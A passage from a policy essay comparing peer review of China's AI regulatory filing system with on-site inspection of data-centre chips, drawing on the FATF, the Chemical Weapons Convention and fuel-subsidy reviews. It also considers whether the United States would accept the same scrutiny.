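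Smuggled chips are also a bigger problem for inspection than for peer review. Anyone who counts the chips in a Chinese data centre will see who made them. If some were American chips that had reached China illegally, the inspection would expose the smuggling even if the site had complied with the AI treaty. China would therefore have a reason to refuse inspection that had nothing to do with dangerous models. Negotiators could agree that inspectors may not pass on such information, or that no one would be punished for chips already in the country, but it would be hard to persuade Washington to accept either. A review of the filing system could avoid the subject because the reviewers would not need to see any chips.

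#### China may accept a review because it reveals little

The strongest objection to peer review is that a government has every reason to invite reviewers if it expects to hide what matters. More governments naturally accept milder reviews. The Cyberspace Administration of China could show a team its offices, its procedures and a few well-prepared developers, then quote the team's compliments in the press.

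Past peer reviews of China produced real criticism, but those reviewers had international standards to work with, and the FATF could mark China down for missing evidence. Reviewers of China's AI oversight would start with neither advantage. They could make up for some of this by choosing their own files, interviewing companies in private and insisting at the outset on publication, but each of these demands would make China less likely to invite them.

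I am most confident that China would accept peer review before inspection if the review were weak. I am much less sure about a demanding review, with files chosen at random and guaranteed publication, although I still expect China would resist it less than an inspection of what the chips are running.

### Could a treaty make inspection acceptable?

The best reason to think China might accept AI inspections is that it already allows international inspections of its chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention. That treaty gave China equal treatment and help with the chemical weapons Japan had abandoned there. An AI treaty with equal duties and a real benefit for China might persuade it in the same way.

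Inspection could benefit China in several ways. Chinese inspectors would gain access to American data centres, and so learn more about the country China most wants to catch up with. The United States might relax some export controls on chips in return for checks on how China used them. Both governments could also conclude that an AI system beyond anyone's control would threaten them equally, which would give them a common interest they lack over subsidies or exchange rates. Their statements about human control suggest this view, though so far only in general terms.

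Better technology would also help. If a sealed device could confirm that a group of chips had stayed below the limit without revealing what they had computed, inspectors would learn far less about the owner's business. China would have to trust the device, so it would probably insist on helping to design it and on taking samples apart to look for hidden transmitters, and the United States would want the same.

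However, China has argued that a weaker nuclear power loses more from disclosure, and it could easily apply the same argument to AI because it has fewer advanced chips than the United States. China could also see a limit on training as an attempt to freeze the American lead. It might prefer to catch up first and negotiate later.

A reciprocal treaty could therefore make inspection acceptable, but it would have to settle much of the dispute over chips. A review can go ahead while that dispute continues. It might also prepare for a treaty by showing each government which agency on the other side keeps the records and whether its staff are competent. However, China might use a successful review as an excuse to refuse anything stronger.

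### Would the United States accept the same review?

The United States has accepted reviews much like the ones China accepted, sometimes with Chinese reviewers on the team. It has hosted an IRRS mission, undergoes FATF evaluations and let Chinese officials question its fuel subsidies. But it left the Paris Agreement in January 2026, and its government may not welcome foreign advice on an industry it regards as a national asset.

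A review team would also have less to examine in the United States, where no federal regulator must clear a chatbot before it opens to the public, though individual states have their own laws. The team could examine the main American testing centre and how the government responds to a dangerous result, but it would have no American filing system to compare with China's. Chinese officials could fairly complain if reviewers spent 12 days on China's rules and then found few American rules to assess.

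American developers would object too. They accuse Chinese companies of copying their models and would not want a Chinese official to read their test results, even in summary. The review's terms could limit company interviews to reviewers from third countries, if Chinese developers got the same protection.

Inspection would meet resistance in Washington as well as Beijing. The law Congress passed in 1998 to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention let the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. The Senate had already insisted that no samples leave the country for testing. A Chinese negotiator who asked for similar exceptions at a data centre would be following the American example.

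The fuel subsidy reviews, with their jointly agreed terms and outside chair, offer the most practical model. For AI, the two governments could start with a question that applies to both systems, such as what officials do when a developer reports that a model has failed a safety test. They could negotiate the terms in the new dialogue. If Washington declined, China could still invite regulators from other countries, as it has for nuclear safety, but it would have less reason to let them publish a frank report while its main competitor faced no such scrutiny.
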